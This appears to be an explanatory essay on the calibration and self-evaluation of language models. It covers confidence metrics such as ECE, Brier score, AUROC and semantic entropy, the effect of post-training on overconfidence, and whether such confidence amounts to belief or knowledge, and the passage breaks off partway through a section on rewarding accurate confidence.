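# Whether language models know what they know, and what that shows about belief and knowledge

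## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that take in text and compute what text is likely to come next. They can answer questions and also evaluate their own answers. When asked, they can state how confident they are, predict which questions they will get right, or decline to answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found this ability largely reliable. Philosophers and engineers still dispute whether "know" is the right word for what the study measured.

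An example adapted from *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the dispute. A user asks a model who directed *Fight Club*, and the model correctly answers "David Fincher". The user then asks how sure it is, and the model writes "95%".

The first question is whether the 95% is accurate. A single answer cannot settle this, because a right answer is compatible with any figure above zero. Researchers have to collect many answers to which the model assigned 95% and count how many are right. If about 95 in 100 are right, the model's confidence matches its accuracy at that level. Researchers call this match calibration.

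Even if the figures pass that test on thousands of questions, it is still an open question whether their accuracy is a reason to say that the model believes or knows that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. An insurer's mortality table gives accurate chances of death for each age group, but nobody thinks the table has beliefs about policyholders. A language model is very different from a table, but any reason to say that the model has beliefs and the table doesn't has to come from something other than the accuracy of the numbers.

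Developers already write as if the second question had a favourable answer. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence "than it actually has". In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". Anthropic's standard compares what the model writes with a confidence the model has whether or not it writes it down. If the model has no such confidence, the 95% can still be accurate or inaccurate, but it cannot be honest in this sense.

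Keeling and Street considered two ways in which talk of a model's confidence might be shorthand, and rejected both. On the first, "the model is 95% confident" abbreviates a claim about which words the model computes as likely to come next. But researchers attribute to models a confidence in claims about films, medicine and logic, which are not claims about which word follows which. On the second, researchers only want a useful number for flagging doubtful answers and do not care what underlies it. This fits poorly with their stated aim, which is often honesty. Kadavath and colleagues give that aim in their opening sentence, and other researchers have warned that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning would be pointless if they only wanted a calibrated number.

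The literal usage persists in technical work. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence function as its credence, or degree of belief, that an answer is correct, and treats that credence as the fair price of a contract that pays one dollar if the answer is right. In the *Fight Club* example, the fair price would be 95 cents. The question is then whether a model's observed behaviour fits any coherent set of such prices.

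### How a model comes to write "95%"

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, which is higher the better the token would continue the text. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $p_k$ is the token's output probability, meaning the probability the model assigns to that token coming next, given the text so far. The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the tokens in the order of their logits, and the division makes the values add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, which a user or developer sets.

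Suppose the only tokens that could follow the question about *Fight Club* were "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia", with logits of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their output probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probability of "David" rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63% at a temperature of 2. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. As it approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, and as it grows without limit, the probabilities become nearly equal.

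Next, in the simplest form of sampling, the program draws one token at random according to the output probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If "David" has a probability of 0.84, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.99 after "David", the probability of the full name is their product, about 0.83. Developers can also restrict the draw, for instance to the few most probable tokens, and the model may then give the same answer every time even though its output probabilities were quite spread out.

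The model produces the "95%" in the same way. The original question, the answer and the follow-up question together become the new input. The network computes output probabilities for the tokens that might begin a reply, perhaps including "95", "90" and "Very", and a random draw selects "95". The answer therefore has both an output probability, which the user normally never sees, and a stated confidence, which the model writes out. The procedure doesn't force these two numbers to agree, so the model might assign 0.83 to "David Fincher" but write 95%, or 90% on another draw. The network also need not treat the answer as its own when it rates it. In the set-up that Kadavath and colleagues used, the models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens that somebody else had supplied.

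### Base models and post-trained models

A network's output probabilities depend on how its developers trained it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal weights until it predicts each next token well. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably do anything else. Given the question about *Fight Club*, it may answer, or it may add a second question, as if it were continuing a quiz.

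Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of prompts with good replies, and then on rankings in which people favour its more helpful and honest replies. In a further stage, they teach the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

In a base model, the output probability of "David" is an estimate of how likely the text is to continue with that word. In a post-trained model, the probability also reflects which replies the developers favoured, and it is harder to say what, if anything, it estimates. A finding about one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other. Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with base models, whereas the chatbots people now ask for a confidence figure are post-trained.

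We cannot conclude that a language model has no beliefs just because it predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the task that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. A model's statements about how sure it is don't by themselves show that it has any confidence, either. Developers train models to reproduce human language, which is full of people saying how sure they are, so a model would probably produce such statements whether or not it had any confidence to report. For this reason Keeling and Street set self-reports aside as evidence that models have credences, though they allow that such reports might count as evidence under the right conditions.

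### Belief, credence and knowledge

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. The same proposition can be expressed in different words, as in "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "*Fight Club* is a film by Fincher."

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states which, together with desires, cause behaviour, while behaviourists treat them as numbers that an observer can derive from a consistent pattern of choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the mentalist kind. These researchers mostly offer reports and frequencies of answers as evidence, not the patterns of choices that a behaviourist would need. They also hope to learn something about the model's processing, which they could not do from a number that causes nothing.

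Knowledge requires more than belief. The proposition must also be true, and the believer must be right in the proper way, not by a lucky guess.

### From self-evaluation to belief

With these terms, the case for saying that a model believes and knows things because it evaluates itself well runs as follows.

- Premise 1: The model's self-evaluations track, question by question, whether it is right.
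- Premise 2: The best explanation of this is an internal state that represents how likely the model is to be right.
- Premise 3: That state guides the model's behaviour as a degree of belief would.
- Conclusion: The model has degrees of belief and, where it is right in the proper way, knowledge.

Premises 2 and 3 match two conditions that Millière and Buckner say theories of representation have converged on. A state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. A representation must also be able to be wrong. Their example is a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Likewise, if an internal state represents the model's chance of being right, it must be able to be high on a question the model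 is about to get wrong, and this must count as an error.

Someone who denies premise 1 holds that the figures do not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model could write 95% after every answer and be right 95% of the time. Its figures would be accurate overall, but the 95% after "David Fincher" would not show whether that answer was more likely to be right than any other. This is why the premise includes the words "question by question". Someone could also deny the premise only for certain subjects or models, since the figures might track correctness in film trivia but not in law, or in one model but not in its successor.

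People who accept the tracking can still challenge premise 2 by explaining the tracking in some other way. In a footnote about models trained to predict which questions they could answer, Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such a model might learn only how hard a question is in general, and nothing about whether it knows the answer itself. *Fight Club* is a famous film, so a model could arrive at its 95% by learning that most sources get this question right. A model might also imitate the tone of people, who write confidently about famous films and hesitantly about obscure ones, and so would often sound sure when it was right. Keeling and Street make the same general objection to a related argument, which infers credences from models' ability to navigate simulated spaces. They call the inference "too quick", since the model may be succeeding by picking up statistical patterns in language.

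Evidence from inside the network rules out some rival explanations, but not all of them. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activations carry information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that they would also do so if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth of the statements. This deliberately far-fetched example shows that a state can carry information about truth without being a belief, let alone a belief that comes in degrees.

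It is also somewhat unclear what the state in premise 2 would be a belief about. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct from asking it whether it can answer a question. The first question is about the world. "David Fincher" is the correct answer if and only if Fincher directed the film, so a high figure could express a credence about Fincher. A high figure in response to the second question would at most express the model's credence about its own abilities.

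Someone who denies premise 3 accepts that the internal state exists but holds that it plays no role, or the wrong role. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers may be able to extract a confidence signal from a model even if the model does not use that signal, for example to decide whether to answer. Even a signal the model uses may not behave as a credence should. Someone who is 95% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should be 5% sure that he did not, and should give the same figure however the question is worded. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni (2025) suggesting that the credences models report break basic rules of probability. It also cites Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that a single verbal report is not enough to justify attributing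 a belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the premise as a prediction problem. They infer one hidden number from some of a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They report that it does for highly capable models. A behaviourist could take this result as nearly all that premise 3 claims. A mentalist would still want to know whether anything inside the network corresponds to the number and causes the responses.

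The step from the premises to the conclusion relies on the assumption that a credence is whatever plays a credence's role, whether in a brain or a computer. Philosophers call the general view functionalism. Keeling and Street note that attributing credences to models requires something like it, but that one can hold it for credences alone, without taking a position on whether models are conscious. A critic who rejects functionalism about belief can accept all three premises without accepting the conclusion.

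If a premise failed, self-evaluation would no longer be a reason to attribute beliefs to models. That would not prove that models have no beliefs. People hold many beliefs whose reliability they judge badly, and a model might do the same.

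## What calibration shows by itself

A model that writes 95% after every answer, as in the earlier example, can be well calibrated without satisfying premise 1. Researchers measure calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### How researchers score confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows. At every confidence level $p$, the answers given with that confidence are right with probability $p$:

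$$P(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Nobody can check this condition directly, because it covers infinitely many confidence levels and a test contains only so many answers. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

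Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE of 0.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$ over all answers, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best score on average by giving the actual probability of being right. Some papers use a version that adds up the squared errors over all the answer options and runs from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

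AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Forecaster A gives a confidence of 0.70 for every answer. Forecaster B gives 0.99 for the seven right answers and 0.90 for the three wrong ones.

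| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster B | 0.277 | 0.243 | 1 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0. The squared error is 0.09 on each right answer and 0.49 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.21. In all 21 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the two answers have the same confidence, so A's AUROC is at chance.

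B's confidence is 0.01 too low on the right answers and 0.90 too high on the wrong ones, which gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. But the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs. Someone who learned to trust B at 0.99 and ignore it at 0.90 would make no mistakes on these questions, whereas A's figures would not help them decide which answers to trust.

The Brier score nevertheless puts A ahead. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, and that *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) applies to confidence in answers, shows why:

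$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy. It is high when the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both forecasters. A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and B's is 0.243 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.243. B has the highest resolution possible here, but its poor calibration raises its score slightly more than its resolution lowers it. You can't tell from a Brier score alone whether a forecaster is good at calibration or at discrimination, so it helps to have the AUROC too.

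ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If 0.90 and 0.99 fell into the same bin, B's ECE would be 0.263. Wide bins can hide calibration errors completely, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

The choice of questions matters even more. A's constant confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated only if A gets seven in ten questions right. If A got four in ten right on a harder set, the same confidence would give an ECE of 0.30.

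### Calibration from outside the model

Engineers can improve a model's calibration after training without changing the network. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits by a fixed number, the temperature $T$ in the softmax formula. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest average log probability on a fresh set of questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and so corrects overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 paper by Cox, who used the same parameter to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

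In one test by Guo and colleagues, this single number reduced the ECE of a 100-category image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Researchers also use the method on language models. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, divided the logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 4.1 before treating its output probabilities as confidence. The method can make calibration worse if a model is already close to calibrated. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that it raised the ECE of one image-analysis method from 0.035 to 0.043.

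Changing the temperature keeps the options within a question in the same order, so the model's accuracy stays the same. If every question has two options, the order of confidence across questions also stays the same, and so does the AUROC. With three or more options, that order can change, and the AUROC can change with it. Suppose a model gives the options on one question 50%, 49% and 1%, and those on another 52%, 24% and 24%. It is slightly more confident in its top answer to the second question. At a temperature of 2, its confidence falls to 47% on the first question and 42% on the second, so it is now more confident in its answer to the first.

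Kumaran and colleagues describe AUROC as invariant to temperature scaling, but this is a little too strong because their questions had four options. In practice, the effect of scaling on AUROC is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three image classifiers and found that temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but barely improved the choice of which answers to accept.

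Using one temperature would help forecaster B little. If we treat B's figure as the probability of "right" against "wrong", changing the temperature moves it towards or away from 0.5 but never across, so B would stay more than 50% confident in its wrong answers. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It can learn any rule for replacing old figures with new ones, as long as a higher old figure never gets a lower new one. From these ten questions it would learn to replace 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0, which would make B perfect on all three measures. It could not improve A's figures, because A gives every answer the same figure and 0.70 is already the best choice.

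An engineer with an answer key can thus supply calibration from outside, but she can't supply discrimination just by relabelling the confidence figures. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that better ranking requires more information about each case, for instance from several independently trained networks. Calibration can also come from the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples helped self-evaluation mainly by improving calibration, not discrimination as measured by AUROC.

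### Is calibration evidence of credence?

Calibration is not sufficient for credence. Forecaster A could be a card with "0.70" printed on it. A table of the share of rainy days in each month can be well calibrated without having beliefs, as can the insurer's mortality table. If calibration were enough for credence, the engineer would have given the image classifier credences by dividing its logits by a number. A language model could also be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated speaker.

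Someone who thinks models have credences might answer that the engineer only converts a state the model already has into the right units, like repainting the scale on a thermometer. Kumaran and colleagues take roughly this view when they call the scaled probabilities an "external readout" of the model's internal confidence. But on this view the model was in that state before anyone calibrated the figures, so calibration isn't what makes the state a credence.

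Keeling and Street raise a related problem with inferring a model's credences from how often it gives each answer. The credences should be encoded in the model's weights, but the frequencies depend on a temperature that the user chooses. They suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, might not be an arbitrary choice. If so, the best evidence of GPT-4o's credences would be its original, overconfident probabilities rather than the calibrated ones.

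Calibration is not necessary for credence either. Someone who is 99% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time is overconfident, which means that their credence of 99% is too high. If only calibrated people had credences, nobody could be overconfident. Credence may require some connection to evidence or truth, since a state whose strength had none would be hard to recognise as a degree of belief. But that requirement is much weaker than calibration, and forecaster B easily meets it.

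Discrimination is therefore the better evidence, though it isn't sufficient for credence by itself. The rain table discriminates somewhat, since its figures are higher for the wet months, but it is useless for a city with a different climate. A language model could similarly have learned that it does well on questions about famous films and badly on questions about minor court cases. Those success rates would not help it with arithmetic. An estimate of its own chance of being right should carry over, at least in part, to new kinds of question.

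Discrimination can carry over to new tasks even when calibration does not. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer, then tested it on other tasks. Its predicted probabilities were often poorly calibrated on these tasks, but its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic. On story completion, its AUROC was only 0.61.

Even when transfer is good, the model may only be recognising which questions are hard in general. A test that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones makes this explanation hard to rule out, because a crude sense of difficulty is enough for a high AUROC on such a test. A better test uses questions that are about equally hard for most models, but that this model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

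### Calibration across many subjects

Calibration on several subjects may show more than calibration on one. A card with one number on it can be calibrated on one set of questions, but it is harder to see how anything could be calibrated on film, law and medicine without some internal estimate of its chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues argue similarly that a model with calibrated answers to "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows.

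Calibration within subjects of different difficulty requires some discrimination. Suppose forecaster A, which always gives 0.70, gets 90 of 100 film questions right and 50 of 100 law questions right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 20 points too low for film and 20 points too high for law. To be calibrated within each subject, A would have to give 0.90 for film and 0.50 for law, which would raise its AUROC over all 200 questions from 0.5 to 0.74. Calibration within narrower groups of questions can require even more discrimination.

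*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for systems that choose between two labels. When a system gives a label a probability of $p$, that probability implies an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. A second program that sees the same inputs can predict the system's errors better than this only if the system is miscalibrated on some subgroup of cases. If the system is calibrated within every subgroup that such a program could pick out, a property known as multicalibration, the program cannot improve on the error estimates implied by the system's own probabilities.

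But engineers can also produce multicalibration from outside the system, by using enough labelled examples to find the subgroups where it is miscalibrated and correcting its figures there. A table with a row for each subgroup would pass the same test. So calibration across many subjects is much better evidence of an internal estimate if nobody has tuned the figures on those subjects.

Base models come close to meeting this condition. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They found base models well calibrated in this sense on several sets of questions, though nobody had trained the models for it. They explain this with a hypothetical model that has 70% confidence in its favoured answer to each of a set of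 questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its training error by making every wording of its favoured answer somewhat less likely on those questions. Training should find such easy improvements if the model can learn them. But to lower the probability of every wording from the first token on, the model must already have some information about which answer it will favour and how strongly.

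The theory predicts that calibration will fail where the model can't anticipate its answer, such as when it has to reason step by step first, and the experiments matched this prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in their explanation and call the mechanism a conjecture, but their work is the best support so far for the claim that calibration across subjects needs an internal estimate.

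The estimate it supports is narrower than a credence that the answer is true. The model has to anticipate what it will say and how often, but it need not know which answer is correct. Its estimates match the truth because it was trained on text that tends to contain the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the replies its developers want, systematically breaks this calibration. Whether a model has credences plausibly depends on something other than calibration. Otherwise, post-training would take away a model's credences, and an engineer could restore them by changing the temperature. It is more plausible that both only change how well the figures match the model's accuracy.

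## Three measures of a model's confidence

Researchers get the confidence figures used to calculate ECE or AUROC in three ways. They can read off the probability that the network assigned to its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often that answer comes back, or ask the model how sure it is. Papers call all three results the model's confidence, although they can differ widely for the same answer.

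### Output probability and P(True)

In the *Fight Club* example, the output probability of "David Fincher" was about 0.83. This figure takes no extra computation, because the network calculates it in the course of answering. But it is the probability of a particular string of words. A model that sometimes writes "Fincher", "It was David Fincher" or "The director is David Fincher" divides its probability among these wordings, so each may get a low figure even if the model never names anyone else. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that researchers can sometimes add up the probabilities of the different wordings, but that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

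Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem on multiple-choice questions by labelling the options with letters. The model only has to produce "(B)", and the probability of that token covers every way of saying that Fincher directed the film. For answers in the model's own words, they used P(True). A researcher puts the question and a proposed answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and takes the output probability of "(A)" as P(True). This is the probability of a verdict on the answer, and different wordings of the answer can all get the same verdict.

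Output probability and P(True) differ most clearly when a question has several right answers. Asked to name any film by Fincher, a model might spread its probability evenly over ten correct titles. Each title would have an output probability of about 0.10, but P(True) could be close to 1 for each.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the weights adjusted during training. The models answered trivia questions, solved arithmetic and word problems, completed stories and wrote short programs, and then judged their own answers. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model was far more often right on answers it gave a P(True) above 0.5 than on its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

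P(True) depended heavily on the prompt, and without worked examples it was typically close to 0.5. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers it has already rated as plausible. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

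Later models did better on lettered options too. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When the models assigned an answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

### Consistency across samples

To measure consistency, a researcher asks the same question many times in separate conversations, groups the answers by meaning, and uses each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. This method doesn't require access to the network's probabilities, but every extra answer takes more computation. Suppose the researcher draws ten samples at temperature 2, where "David" has a probability of 63%, and gets Fincher six times, Tarantino three times and Coppola once. The consistency of "David Fincher" is then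 0.6.

Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread of answers in one number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps. They sample several answers, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and calculate the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. Kuhn and colleagues estimate it by adding up the output probabilities of the samples in each group, but a researcher who cannot see those probabilities can use the share of samples instead. For the ten answers about *Fight Club*, this gives

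$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, if they had ten different meanings. If the six samples naming Fincher all used different words and the researcher counted each wording separately, the entropy would be 1.97 nats, and the model would look much less certain about the director than it is.

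Semantic entropy has one value for each question, whereas consistency is measured separately for each answer. The entropy is 0.90 whether the user is asking about Fincher or Coppola, although the model named one of them six times as often as the other. Semantic entropy also depends on the temperature. Calculated from the output probabilities of the three first names, it is about 0.52 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.91 at a temperature of 2, even though the network is the same. Entropies from studies that sampled at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

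### Stated confidence

The third procedure is to ask the model "How sure are you?" and record its answer, such as "95%". Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this, and the figure applies to the claim that Fincher directed the film, however the model worded it. But pretraining doesn't teach a model to state its own success rate, so a base model has to learn this some other way.

Lin and colleagues showed that a model could learn to state its confidence. They measured how often GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, solved various types of arithmetic problem. They then trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems to follow each answer with its success rate on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type of subtraction right, it was trained to write "30%" after every answer to a problem of that type.

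On new problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better). The answer's output probability scored 0.374, a trained version of P(True) scored 0.337, and giving the same confidence every time scored 0.341. On multiplication and division, however, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than constant confidence (0.153) and worse than output probability (0.104). The skill therefore carried over only partly to new problems. The training targets were averages over types of problem, so a model could match them by recognising the type without evaluating its particular answer. Lin and colleagues did rule out some simpler cues, such as the size of the numbers in the problem.

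Models without such training mostly state high confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to professional law, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated figures were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and the average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. More capable models did better, but even GPT-4's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence.

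In one of their results, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like forecaster A. When it reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but the confidence ratings were no help in finding the mistakes. Other prompts also lowered the calibration error while barely improving discrimination.

Xiong and colleagues compared the confidence GPT-3.5 stated in one step-by-step answer with the agreement among five such answers. Agreement was the better measure, with an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.56 for stated confidence. The difference was larger on maths problems (0.93 against 0.55) than on law questions (0.66 against 0.52). Agreement works when the model reaches the right answer repeatedly and its mistakes vary. Wrong calculations can end in many different numbers, but a multiple-choice law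 question has only a few wrong options, so wrong answers are more likely to match.

### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining and reinforcement learning push output probabilities in different directions. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some group apart any further, and its favoured answer is right on 84% of them, with one alternative right on the rest. Let $q$ be the output probability it gives to the favoured answer. Pretraining scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. The average score is

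$$0.84 \ln q + 0.16 \ln(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.84$, so pretraining favours a calibrated probability. If developers instead give the model one point for each right answer, the average reward is

$$0.84q + 0.16(1-q)$$

This rises until $q = 1$, so the model gets the most reward by always giving the favoured answer. Its output probability then no longer shows that the answer is wrong 16% of the time.

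Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect in a version of their model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. Its output probabilities were badly overconfident, although a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 raised the same concern about that model's post-training. The problem also occurs with methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration in its comparison for one of these methods, direct preference optimisation.

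Consistency also becomes less well calibrated, because it is measured by sampling from the same output probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues tested post-trained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that they were not reliably calibrated on this measure, whether they answered in a word, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was often the better calibrated measure in post-trained models. They describe this as a comparison with the models' probabilities, but companies did not release those probabilities for many models. The researchers estimated them from the share of ten samples that agreed, so the comparison is with consistency. The table gives the ECE for two of their five models on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

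| | Agreement among ten samples | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model proposed four answers with a probability for each, and Tian and colleagues took the most probable one. People also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before committing to an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that P(True) improved on short answers when the prompt also contained five of the model's own answers to the same question.

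These results look much better than those of Xiong and colleagues, but the two studies are compatible. Models habitually state high confidence, which fits easy trivia questions better than harder problems. The advantage of stated confidence in the table is also limited to calibration. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy improves as a user discards the least confident answers, and on trivia, agreement among GPT-4's answers did slightly better by this measure than its stated confidence (0.950 against 0.937).

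### Overconfidence in 2025 and 2026

Small post-trained models still state high confidence after nearly every answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, 1,000 trivia questions. The model got only 57.2% of them right, but 97.7% of its stated confidences were near the maximum, and they had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its output probabilities for the first token had an AUROC of 0.701, so those probabilities contained information that the stated confidences lacked.

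In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found comparable errors in other model families. They asked each model a factual question and then had it rate its answer from 0 to 99. On the PopQA question set, the ECE was 0.49 for the three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 0.57 for the version of Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size. It was 0.65 for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, so a somewhat larger model is not always better calibrated.

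All of these models are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Xiong and colleagues saw steady improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is a reason to expect better figures from larger models. But Cacioli reports that stated confidence also failed his validity checks in seven frontier models he had tested earlier. The evidence is therefore strong that overconfidence persists in small models, but weaker on how much of it remains in the largest.

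Training a model to reason can make its stated confidence less informative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with one point for each right answer. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. It would be 37 points too confident, and its squared error would be 1 on the 37% of answers it got wrong and 0 on the others. The ECE was higher before training, at 0.53, but it fell because the model answered more questions correctly, not because its confidence became more informative.

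### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward so that stated confidence counted too. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the confidence that the model writes. The reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

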